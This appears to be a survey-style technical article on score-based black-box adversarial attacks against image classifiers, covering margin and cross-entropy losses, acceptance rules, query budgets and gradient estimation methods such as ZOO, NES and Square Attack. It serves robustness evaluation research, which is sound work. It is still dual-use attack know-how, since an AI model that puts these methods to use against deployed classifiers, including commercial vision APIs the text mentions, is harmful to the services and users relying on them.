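# Score-based black-box attacks on classifiers: margin loss, candidate generators, acceptance rules and query budgets

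## What is a score-based black-box attack, and what does its standard loop look like?

A score-based black-box attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier err, using only the scores the classifier returns for each class. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. Most work is on image classifiers, usually tested on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

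A classifier assigns an input to one of K classes. A neural network does this in two stages: its last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability because softmax preserves order. A score is a logit or a probability, whichever the classifier returns. A query consists of one input sent to the classifier and the scores it returns.

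An adversarial example is a misclassified input that differs very little from one the classifier gets right. In the image case described by the US standards agency NIST (2025), a person still recognises the original class in the altered picture. Researchers define "very little" exactly by fixing a perturbation ball, the set of inputs within a distance ε (the radius) of the original.

That distance is usually measured in one of two ways. Under the l∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values run from 0 to 1, an l∞ ball of radius 0.05 lets the attacker change every value by up to 0.05, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Under the l2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used an l∞ radius of 0.05 and an l2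 radius of 5 on ImageNet, which allow very different changes. An input to Inception-v3, one of the networks attacked in the paper, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. Changing all of them by 0.05 gives an l2 distance of about 26, roughly five times the l2 radius. Changing 25 values from 0 to 1 stays within the l2 radius but far exceeds the l∞ radius. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and radius.

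Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that the bound exists so that the change does not alter the true label. A norm is only a stand-in for this condition, and neither norm measures what a person sees. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, called the best measure of similarity an open question, and norm balls are still the convention nine years later.

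An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any class other than the original one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it predicts one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are at least as hard, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so experimenters allow them more queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of black-box attacks, allowed 100,000 queries per image for targeted attacks and 10,000 for untargeted ones.

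### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel value affects the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model that it fully controls, hoping they also fool the target. In a label-only attack, often called decision-based, the attacker queries the target but learns only the predicted class. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target and receives a number for every class.

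Almost any change to the input changes the classifier's scores, so an attacker can use them to judge whether it is getting closer to the boundary between two classes. The label changes only when the input crosses that boundary, so most label-only queries near the original image provide no useful information. Javeri and colleagues therefore describe score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often. Zheng and colleagues explain that the two kinds of attack also search in opposite directions. A score-based attack starts from an input that the classifier gets right and tries to cross the boundary without leaving the ball, while a label-only attack starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it back towards the original.

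### The constrained problem and the margin loss

Let $x_0$ be the original image, $y$ its class, $d$ the number of pixel values and $f_k(x)$ the score of class $k$. The attack tries to solve

$$\min_{x} \; L(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x \in [0,1]^d$$

where $p$ is ∞ or 2. The second constraint keeps $x$ a valid image. A pixel value of 0.98 cannot rise by 0.05, so the attacker searches the ball intersected with the cube of valid images rather than the whole ball.

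The usual choice for $L$ is the margin loss, the lead of the original class over its closest rival:

$$L(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x)$$

In an untargeted attack, the margin loss is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it errs. For a targeted attack on class $t$, the loss becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the score of $t$. In both cases the attacker only needs an input with a loss below zero, which is easier than finding the true minimum, though the margin may not be the best quantity to minimize.

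Published definitions of the margin loss differ in small ways that can cause implementation errors. Javeri and colleagues write the loss as the largest score minus the second largest. This equals the margin loss while the classifier is correct, but it is never negative, so an attacker has to check the predicted label separately. Zheng and colleagues set negative losses to zero and count zero as success, whereas Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, require a value below zero. These two success conditions differ only when classes tie exactly.

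### The loop

Fu and colleagues write the standard attack as a loop of a few lines. The version here also stores the best loss so far, as Square Attack does, so the attacker never has to query the same input twice.

```
input:  original x0, candidate generator G, query budget n

query x0
y0   <- class with the highest score
x    <- x0
best <- L(x0, y0)

while best > 0 and queries remain:
    x_new <- G(x)            # always inside the ball
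    query x_new
    if L(x_new, y0) < best:
        x    <- x_new
        best <- L(x_new, y0)

return x                     # success if best < 0
```

The reference class `y0` is the classifier's prediction for the original input. Experimenters normally attack only inputs that the classifier gets right, in which case `y0` is also the true class.

The candidate generator, G, takes the current input and proposes another one inside the ball. Fu and colleagues observe that research since 2017 has concentrated on making this step efficient. Some generators sample a change at random, while others first estimate the slope of the loss, which uses extra queries from the same budget. The loop can therefore run far fewer times than the number of queries. With the 2,500-query budget in Fu and colleagues' experiments, an attack can test 2,499 candidates after the original if its generator uses no queries,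 but only 49 if the generator uses 49 queries per candidate.

The `if` line is the acceptance rule, which here keeps a candidate only when its margin loss is lower. Random search follows this exactly, but in the textbook form of gradient estimation that Javeri and colleagues give, the attacker estimates the slope, steps downhill, projects the result back into the ball and moves on without checking that the loss fell. This can still be written as the same loop with a rule that accepts every candidate, but the two families then differ in their acceptance rules as well as their generators.

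### A run by hand

Suppose a classifier knows three classes, cat, dog and fox, and returns logits in that order. The original image is a cat.

| Query | Logits returned | Margin loss | Best before | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | (4.0, 2.5, 1.0) | 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 | none | starts here |
| 2 | (3.6, 2.7, 1.2) | 3.6 − 2.7 = 0.9 | 1.5 | keeps the candidate |
| 3 | (3.7, 2.6, 1.1) | 3.7 − 2.6 = 1.1 | 0.9 | discards the candidate |
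| 4 | (2.9, 3.1, 1.4) | 2.9 − 3.1 = −0.2 | 0.9 | stops with success |

The candidate at query 3 has a margin of 1.1, which is better for the attacker than the original image's 1.5. The loop still discards it because it compares each candidate with the best input so far, which is the one from query 2. The generator builds the fourth input from that one, and the third query still counts toward the query budget. At query 4, "dog" scores higher than "cat" and the loop ends. The softmax probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are now 0.41 and 0.50, compared with 0.79 and 0.18 for the original image.

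Either of two changes to the set-up would have made this attack fail against the same classifier. With a budget of three queries, the attack would have stopped at a margin of 0.9, and the evaluator would have recorded that the image withstood it. If the attacker had needed the classifier to output "fox", the targeted loss would have fallen from 3.0 on the original image to 1.7 at query 4, still well above zero.

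### The loop in four blocks

Zheng and colleagues put 29 query-based attacks into one codebase by dividing each into the same four blocks. Initialisation picks the starting point. The query block sends an input to the classifier and collects the scores. The perturbation generation block is G, and the acceptance check is the `if` line. The last three blocks repeat until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

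The loop above starts at the original image, but an attack can also start from a perturbed one. Square Attack's l∞ version first lays vertical stripes one pixel wide over the image, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. On VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, the median successful attack needed a single query, so the stripes alone often sufficed.

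Separating the blocks makes it possible to tell which one causes a difference in results. Two published attacks usually differ in several blocks at once, and often in code and target models too, so a gap between their success rates cannot be traced to any one difference. If only one block changes, the gap can be attributed to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the starting point of their Square Attack this way. They replaced the stripes with a uniformly random start and kept the generator, the acceptance rule, the network (a ResNet-50), the radius and the 10,000-query limit. The average number of queries rose from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. Both versions succeeded on every image, so comparing success rates alone would have missed the effect. Fu and colleagues likewise kept Square Attack's generator and changed only the acceptance rule.

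However, such a test measures a block's effect only in combination with the other blocks. The stripes work because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, are very sensitive to them, and the gain may well be smaller on another type of network. The blocks are also harder to separate when a generator issues its own queries, because a change to "perturbation generation" then changes how much of the budget is left for testing candidates.

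### Where the attacks came from, and why evaluators use them

Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently published gradient-based attacks in 2013. NIST treats these as the start of the modern line of work, but they needed full access to the model. Attackers without it typically trained a substitute for the target and relied on adversarial examples transferring between the two. In 2017 Chen and colleagues introduced ZOO, which needs no substitute. It nudges a pixel value up and down, queries both versions and uses the difference in loss to estimate the slope (a finite difference). ZOO minimised the squared size of the change plus a weighted loss, as a leading white-box attack of the time did, rather than searching within a fixed ball. It came close to that attack's success rate but took much longer to run. Work in 2018 and 2019 looked for ways to estimate the slope with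 fewer queries. Later attacks did not estimate it at all. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues (2019), tries a small step along one direction and, if that fails, the opposite step. Square Attack, which appeared in late 2019 and at a conference in 2020, changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that lower the loss. Its underlying method, random search, goes back to Rastrigin in 1963.

Papers from 2026 still use these older categories and attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides score-based attacks into slope estimators and random search, as Javeri and colleagues do. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six existing attacks, including SimBA and Square Attack, to supply the missing gradient for an attack that works through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack in their 2026 experiments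 because, they say, BlackboxBench found it the strongest score-based attack, but this overstates the finding. In that benchmark, Zheng and colleagues rank Square Attack first among random-search attacks and MCG, which also uses a surrogate model, first overall.

These attacks are useful even when evaluators have the model's parameters, because some defences cause gradient masking, where the gradient at the input is tiny or misleading although adversarial examples remain close by. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, and the evaluator reports robustness that the model doesn't have. Random search doesn't use gradients, so it avoids this problem.

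Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist l∞ changes. In an l2 ball of radius 2, PGD left 79.6% of the images correctly classified after one run and 59.8% after 100 restarts. Square Attack left 16.7% after one run of at most 10,000 queries. On a second digit classifier, defended by Clean Logit Pairing and attacked in an l∞ ball of radius 0.3, PGD left 62.4% after one run and 4.1% after 10,000 restarts. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left 6.1%.

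The same experiments show that black-box attacks can also overestimate robustness. On the first network, Bandits left 80.1% of the images correct, no better than a single run of PGD. Bandits estimates the gradient from score differences, so it inherits the gradient's flaws. But SimBA, which doesn't estimate the gradient, did worse and left 87.6% correct. Andriushchenko and colleagues elsewhere identify its small steps, which it cannot later undo, as a weakness. Avoiding gradients removes one cause of overestimated robustness, but a poor candidate generator, a small query budget or a defence that alters the returned scores can still lead to the same error. Evaluators therefore tend to run Square Attack alongside white-box attacks rather than instead of them. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, their ensemble for robustness testing, and found that it beat the white-box attacks on all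 nine handwritten-digit models they tried.

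## Why minimise the margin, and when does another loss work better?

In the standard loop, the sign of the margin loss shows whether an untargeted attack has succeeded, and its size ranks the candidates that have not succeeded yet. Every candidate before the last fails, so the attack depends on that ranking to make progress.

The version of Square Attack in torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, uses the margin to decide when to stop, but lets the user choose either the margin or the cross-entropy to compare candidates. The cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log p for a class with probability p. An untargeted attacker wants it high for the original class, and a targeted attacker wants it low for the target. With the cross-entropy setting, the code still keeps any candidate whose margin is zero or less, even if its cross-entropy is worse than the best so far. So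 the loss used to compare candidates doesn't need to detect success, and the choice between losses depends on which one guides the search better.

### Clipping and ties at zero

Zheng and colleagues clip the margin Δ at zero, using the loss max(0, Δ). Carlini and Wagner (2017), whose white-box attack is the usual source for this family of losses, clip it at −κ instead, for some κ ≥ 0 that the attacker chooses. Clipping does not change how failing candidates rank, so in a loop that stops at the first success it changes only the last loss recorded. It matters when the attacker wants to continue until the wrong class leads comfortably, because clipping at zero gives every success the same loss.

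The clipped form also gives zero for an exact tie as well as for a clear success. Under the stricter condition of Fu and colleagues, a tie ends the attack as a failure with queries left over, because their loop runs only while the loss is above zero. The torchattacks loop also stops at zero and then looks up the top class, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. It is better to continue at zero (`best >= 0` in the loop's condition) and count success only below it. Ties are rare between full-precision logits but common once an interface rounds its scores.

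### Two quantities called the margin

The top-two margin of Javeri and colleagues, which they compute on probabilities, is easy to confuse with the margin fixed on the original class. Fu and colleagues define both, the fixed one in their equation 1 and the top-two one in their equation 2. The two part once the classifier errs, as in this example, where the original class is "cat":

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Margin fixed on "cat" | Top-two margin |
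|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2.8, 3.2, 1.0) | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The second input is a successful adversarial example, but a loop that compares top-two margins, with the first input as its best so far, would reject it because 0.4 is larger than 0.1. Gradient estimation has the same problem, because beyond the boundary the downhill direction of the top-two margin leads back towards the boundary.

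The top-two margin makes more sense for the defender. Fu and colleagues' defence adjusts the gap between the top two scores separately for each query, so it needs no record of the attacker's starting class.

### Logits and probabilities can disagree

The logit margin and the probability margin of an input always have the same sign, but they can rank two inputs differently. Suppose the first class is the original one:

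| Logits | Logit margin | Probability margin | Probability margin after doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −10) | 1.0 | 0.462 | 0.762 |
| (2, 0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.436 | 0.770 |

An attacker who minimises the logit margin keeps the first input, and one who minimises the probability margin keeps the second. The reason is visible when the probability margin is written in terms of the logit margin $m = z_y - z_t$, where $t$ is the strongest rival:

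$$p_y - p_t = p_y\,(1 - e^{-m})$$

The factor $p_y$ depends on all the classes. In the second input, two rivals share the remaining probability, which lowers $p_y$ to 0.62 from 0.73 in the first, although neither rival is as close to winning. This can't happen with only two classes, because the probability margin is then a strictly increasing function of $m$ alone.

The last column shows another weakness of probabilities. Doubling every logit changes no prediction and doubles both logit margins, but it reverses the order of the probability margins. An attack that uses probabilities can therefore behave differently on two networks that differ only in the scale of their logits.

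Probabilities also barely change with the logits when the classifier is very confident. With two classes, the probability margin is about four billionths below 1 at a logit margin of 20, and about eleven billionths below 1 at a logit margin of 19. Both round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the attacker can't tell that the input with the logit margin of 19 is better.

In ZOO, Chen and colleagues avoided much of this by taking logarithms first. Their loss uses $\log p_y - \log p_t$, with a floor at −κ as in Carlini and Wagner's loss. Softmax divides every class by the same sum, which cancels in the difference:

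$$\log p_y - \log p_t = z_y - z_t$$

An attacker who receives precise probabilities can recover the logit margin between two classes without seeing the logits, by subtracting one class's log-probability from the other's. If the interface rounds the probabilities, taking logarithms doesn't restore the lost digits.

### When the scale of the loss matters

An acceptance rule that only checks which of two losses is smaller makes the same decisions after any strictly increasing rescaling of the loss. Untargeted SimBA, for instance, lowers the probability $p_y$ of the original class. Replacing $p_y$ with $\log p_y$, which amounts to maximising cross-entropy, would leave its decisions unchanged, apart from rounding. Moving from logit margins to probability margins is not such a rescaling, because the probability margin also depends on the logits of the remaining classes.

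Multiplying the logits by the same positive factor on every query has no effect on random search with the logit margin. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* changes the factor from query to query, so two observed losses are no longer on the same scale.

Gradient estimation also depends on the size of the differences in loss. In the estimator that Javeri and colleagues give, the attacker adds several small random changes to the input, multiplies each by the resulting change in the loss, and averages the results. If the loss doubles everywhere, so does the estimate, and with a fixed step size the attacker moves twice as far. A nonlinear rescaling, such as taking the logarithm, changes some steps more than others. A fall in $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.8 is the same size as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but on the logarithmic scale the second is almost six times as large. Dividing the estimate by its length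 removes most of this effect when the random changes are small, because a smooth rescaling then changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

### Untargeted attacks: margin against cross-entropy

Cross-entropy on the original class also ignores where the lost probability goes, and rescaling cannot fix this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which the attack fails for this reason. It uses a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The original point (0, −1) belongs to class 1, and the attacker may move it by an l2 distance of up to 0.8.

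| Point | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Margin | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Best for cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Best for the margin, (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.399 | −0.13 | 3 |

The cross-entropy attack finds the point in the ball where class 1 has the lowest probability, but the classifier still correctly predicts class 1 there. At the adversarial point, class 1 has a slightly higher probability, but class 3 has a higher one still. More queries wouldn't help, because the attack has already minimised the probability of class 1, and that is the wrong objective for finding a misclassified point.

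The most direct recent comparison of losses in a black-box attack is in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026). They ran untargeted Square Attack on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with an l∞ radius of 8/255 and up to 15,000 iterations of one query each. They also tested a remedy for cross-entropy, which was to run the attack untargeted briefly and then fix the leading wrong class as the target for the rest of the budget.

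| Loss | Success rate | Median iterations of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, then a fixed target | 98.0% | 756 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 366 |
| Margin, then a fixed target | 98.7% | 396 |

Plain cross-entropy and the margin have similar medians, so they work about equally fast on typical images. The gap comes from hard images, and Tariolle and Yger attribute it to "class drift", in which the attack advances towards one wrong class, then switches to another. Fixing a target nearly closes the gap for cross-entropy and doesn't help the margin, which already includes the score of the strongest wrong class. However, fixing a random wrong class as the target made cross-entropy worse, cutting Square Attack's success rate from 81% with no target to 53% in their runs of 10,000 iterations.

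The exact size of the gap is less certain. The main experiments used 100 images with one run each, and a rate of 98.7% can't come from 100 single runs, so the rows may not cover the same images. On the other four standard networks, Square Attack with cross-entropy already succeeded on every image, so a better loss could not raise the success rate. The attack can also drift between more classes on ImageNet, which has a thousand, than it could on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

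Fixing a target made no significant difference on two networks trained to resist adversarial examples, tested with 50 images. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never did. If a fixed target is a reasonable proxy for the margin, as Tariolle and Yger argue, the choice of loss may matter least on robust models, which are the ones evaluators most want to measure.

The paper recommends its method for attacks such as SimBA on the grounds that the margin needs logits. The method raised SimBA's success rate on the ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. But anyone who receives the probabilities of the top two classes can compute the log-probability margin without logits, so SimBA with that loss would have been the natural comparison.

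### Targeted attacks: why Square Attack switches to cross-entropy

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues went the other way. They found that the targeted margin, the best score among the other classes minus the target's score, wasted queries, particularly on ImageNet. They replaced it with the cross-entropy on the target class $t$:

$$L(x, t) = -f_t(x) + \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

Their proposed explanation is that the strongest competing class changes from one iteration to the next, so that the changes made to the image tend to cancel. The loss itself can't go back up, because the attack accepts only improvements. But the scores behind it can go round in circles, as in this made-up run with a target and two competitors, A and B:

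| | Target | A | B | Targeted margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.41 |
| After candidate 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.50 |
| After candidate 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.41 |

An attack that minimises the margin accepts both candidates. The first lowers A's score and raises B's, and the second does the reverse. After both steps, the target's score is unchanged and its cross-entropy is back where it began. An attack that minimises cross-entropy would have rejected the first candidate, because the sum in that loss includes B's rise as well as A's fall.

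Andriushchenko and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis and give no figures comparing the two losses. A direct test would record the strongest competitor at every step and check whether frequent switches go with slow progress, but that test still seems to be missing. Tariolle and Yger's result does not clearly count against the hypothesis. The margin did well in their runs even though its strongest competitor was free to change, but those attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attack needs only one competitor to overtake the original class, so following the closest one is sensible. A targeted attack on ImageNet has to put its target above 999 other classes, and lowering one of them helps little if another takes its place.

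Cross-entropy on the target is never negative, so the attack can't use its sign to tell whether it has succeeded. A value below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees success because the target then has more than half the probability, but the target can also win with much less than half. So the attack also has to check the label or compute the margin.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also uses a margin loss for untargeted attacks and a cross-entropy type of loss for targeted ones, but torchattacks defaults to the margin loss for both. Anyone who runs its targeted Square Attack with the default loss is using the one that the attack's inventors rejected, and may underestimate the attack.

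### Rounded scores and top-k lists

Many interfaces omit some scores or return them imprecisely. If probabilities are rounded to two decimals, a candidate that lowers $p_y$ from 0.792 to 0.788 appears to change nothing, so a rule that accepts only strict improvements rejects it. Rounding can also create a false tie. Probabilities of 0.404 and 0.396 both become 0.40, and an attacker who counts a zero margin as success would stop while the original class still leads. If the runner-up's probability rounds to 0.00, its logarithm is undefined, so the log-probability margin can't be computed.

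*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) argues that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss still works well under coarse rounding, whereas attacks based on cross-entropy fail because two neighbouring queries often return the same value, making the estimated slope zero. This argument can be only partly right, because if two queries return identical scores for every class, any loss computed from them is identical too. But the margin depends on two scores, so it can change when the rival class's score changes and the other does not.

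A top-k interface returns scores for only the k highest classes. An untargeted attack needs only two, because the original class and its closest competitor are the top two for as long as the classifier is right. The attacker can therefore compute the margin exactly until the attack succeeds. With k = 1, the attacker sees only the original class's score. SimBA can still run untargeted because it uses only that score, but ignoring the other classes leads to class drift. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) assumed only that the scores are continuous and demonstrated the attack on Google Cloud Vision.

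The scores in such a list need not be softmax probabilities. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) notes that many cloud services return top-k scores that don't sum to 1, in which case taking logarithms may not recover a logit margin. Its attack lowers the original label's score until that label drops off the list, then picks a label from the current list as its target and raises that label's score. This attack chose its target partway through eight years before Tariolle and Yger published what they believed was the first study of the idea.

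Targeted attacks are affected more, because the target is usually missing from the list for the original image and the attacker has no score to improve. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) solves this by starting from an image of the target class. The attacker then gradually shrinks the permitted l∞ distance from the original image while raising the target's probability and keeping the target on the list. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) extends the method to interfaces that return a ranked list of k labels without scores. It gives each input the value k minus the target's rank, then averages this over many randomly perturbed copies, each requiring one query, to obtain a smoother substitute for a probability.

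Even a genuine score may help an attacker little without a method that uses it well. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed explicitly for top-k scores. They adapted Square Attack to this setting and tested it on targeted attacks with 100,000 queries and only the top class's score. The adapted attack clearly beat the existing top-k attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label. An attacker who receives the score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the shortfall comes from the top-k methods rather than the information available. Javeri and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Tariolle and Yger (all 2026) still assume that the attacker receives a score for every class.

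## How does gradient estimation produce candidates, and what does it cost in queries?

In gradient estimation, the attacker makes several tiny changes to the input, called probes, and measures how the loss responds. The attacker uses these measurements to estimate which direction lowers the loss, then takes one larger step that way to produce the candidate. Each probe uses one query, so a candidate can require anywhere from two queries to half a million, depending on how the attacker chooses the probes.

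### From two queries to a slope

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the current input $x$, a list of $d$ slopes with one for each pixel value. If the attacker moves a small distance $h$ along a direction $u$, the loss becomes

$$L(x + hu) = L(x) + h\langle g, u\rangle + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,u^\top H u + \dots$$

Here $\langle g, u\rangle$ is the inner product, which gives the slope along $u$, and $H$ describes the curvature. Subtracting $L(x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives the one-sided difference, whose error shrinks in proportion to $h$. The curvature term is the same at $x - hu$, so an attacker who queries both sides can cancel it:

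$$s = \frac{L(x + hu) - L(x - hu)}{2h} \approx \langle g, u\rangle$$

The error of this two-sided difference shrinks with $h^2$, but $m$ two-sided differences need $2m$ queries, compared with $m + 1$ for one-sided differences, which share the query at $x$.

To get a vector from these slopes, the attacker multiplies each direction by its slope and averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i u_i$$

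For an image with two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, the loss $2a - b$ has gradient (2, −1). Probing along (1, 1) gives a slope of 1, so the estimate is (1, 1). Its second entry has the wrong sign, but lowering both pixels by 0.1 still lowers the loss by 0.1. On a linear loss, a step against such an estimate never raises the loss, because the estimate's inner product with the gradient $g$ is an average of squares. However, probing along (1, 2) gives a slope of zero, so the estimate is zero and gives no direction to step in.

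### The projected step

If the estimate $\hat g$ is right, the step of size η that lowers the loss most is $-\eta\,\hat g / \|\hat g\|_2$ under the l2 norm and $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ under the l∞ norm. The l∞ step moves every pixel value by η and uses only the signs of the estimate.

The step may leave the perturbation ball, so the attacker projects the result to the nearest point in the ball. This means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value for l∞, or scaling the total change down to length ε if it is longer for l2. The attacker then clips the values to between 0 and 1. This can't push the image out of the ball, because the original values lie in that range.

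Only the candidate has to lie in the ball. Probes can fall slightly outside it, since they serve only to measure a slope.

### One pixel value at a time

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to probe each pixel value separately. Inception-v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 images, which have 268,203 values, so a single step needs 536,406 queries with two-sided differences or 268,204 with one-sided differences. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports a 2018 price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 for one commercial image classifier. At that rate, the two-sided gradient would cost about $1,280.

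In ZOO, Chen and colleagues therefore estimated only part of the gradient at each step. The attack picks 128 input values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, and updates only those values. One more query at the current input also gives the curvature along each of them. In their tests, however, Newton's method, which needs the curvature, was slower than Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each value's step size from its past slopes.

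Chen and colleagues also shrank the search space. ZOO searched over a 32 × 32 × 3 grid of changes and enlarged the result to the size of the image, which left 3,072 numbers to choose. In untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet images, it succeeded on 88.9%, with l2 changes about three times as large as those of the white-box attack it imitated. Chen and colleagues note that the 1,500 iterations evaluated only 192,000 slopes, fewer than the image has pixel values. But each slope takes two queries, so an attack that ran all 1,500 iterations used at least 384,000 queries.

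A coarse grid may not contain any adversarial example. On one image of a bagel, ZOO failed to find even an untargeted one in the 32 × 32 grid. The attack then enlarged the grid in stages to 128 × 128 and made the network classify the bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the staged enlargement, it had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

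### Random directions in opposite pairs

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* replaced single pixels with directions that change the whole image. Each entry of $u$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the attacker queries both $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$. The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a general technique for optimising without gradients. Strictly, it estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of $L$ over random changes of width σ:

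$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\,u\big]$$

The paper used σ = 0.001 and followed each estimate with a sign step of 0.01. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an l∞ radius of 0.05, the method succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries and a cap of one million. The paper claimed an improvement of two to three orders of magnitude over earlier gradient estimation, but ZOO minimised l2 distance while this attack worked in an l∞ ball, so their results aren't directly comparable.

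The text and pseudocode imply different numbers of queries per step. The text describes a population of 50 probes, made up of 25 opposite pairs, which takes 50 queries. The pseudocode draws $n$ directions and queries both sides of each, which would take 100 queries if $n = 50$. If each step takes 50 queries, the median attack took 231 steps. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues made a similar slip by counting one query per step, although their one-sided formula needs $m + 1$. Comparing budgets therefore requires checking whether each paper counts steps or queries.

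| Method | Directions per step | Queries per step | Full steps in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value, two-sided | 268,203 | 536,406 | 0 |
| ZOO | 128 | 256 | 39 |
| NES with 50 probes | 25 | 50 | 200 |
| Bandits | 1 | 2 | 5,000 |

These counts exclude queries that check whether the candidate has succeeded. In the Bandits pseudocode, the attack looks up the predicted class before every step, which adds a third query.

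### Why dimension matters

A common measure of an estimate's quality is its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the $m$ directions are random, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Dropping the factor $1/m$, which doesn't affect direction, the estimate is the part of $g$ that lies in the space they span, and

$$\cos^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle g, u_i\rangle^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

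If the attacker probed all $d$ orthogonal directions, the squared directional derivatives would sum to $\|g\|^2$. No random direction is favoured, so each contributes $1/d$ of that total on average, and probing $m$ directions gives an expected squared cosine of $m/d$ between the estimate and the true gradient. The result is also approximately true for NES, because its normally distributed directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

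| Search space | $d$ | Typical cosine, $m$ = 100 | Directions for a cosine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 × 299 × 3 image | 268,203 | 0.019 | 10,728 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 image | 150,528 | 0.026 | 6,021 |
| 50 × 50 tiles, three channels | 7,500 | 0.115 | 300 |
| ZOO's 32 × 32 × 3 grid | 3,072 | 0.180 | 123 |

In the last two rows, the cosine is relative to the part of the gradient that the coarse grid can represent. If that part has a cosine of 0.5 with the full gradient, the tiles give 0.115 × 0.5, or about 0.058, which is still better than the 0.026 without tiles on a 224-pixel image. Tiles help only because real gradients vary smoothly enough across the image. A gradient with no spatial pattern would have a cosine of about 0.22 with its tiled version, and the tiles would give 0.115 × 0.22, or about 0.026 again.

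A gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the true gradient may be accurate enough for an attack. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single l∞ step of 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of pixel values and random signs for the rest. More than 60% of the images were misclassified. The random signs cancel on average, so if the loss is roughly linear, such a step lowers it by about a fifth as much as a step with every sign correct.

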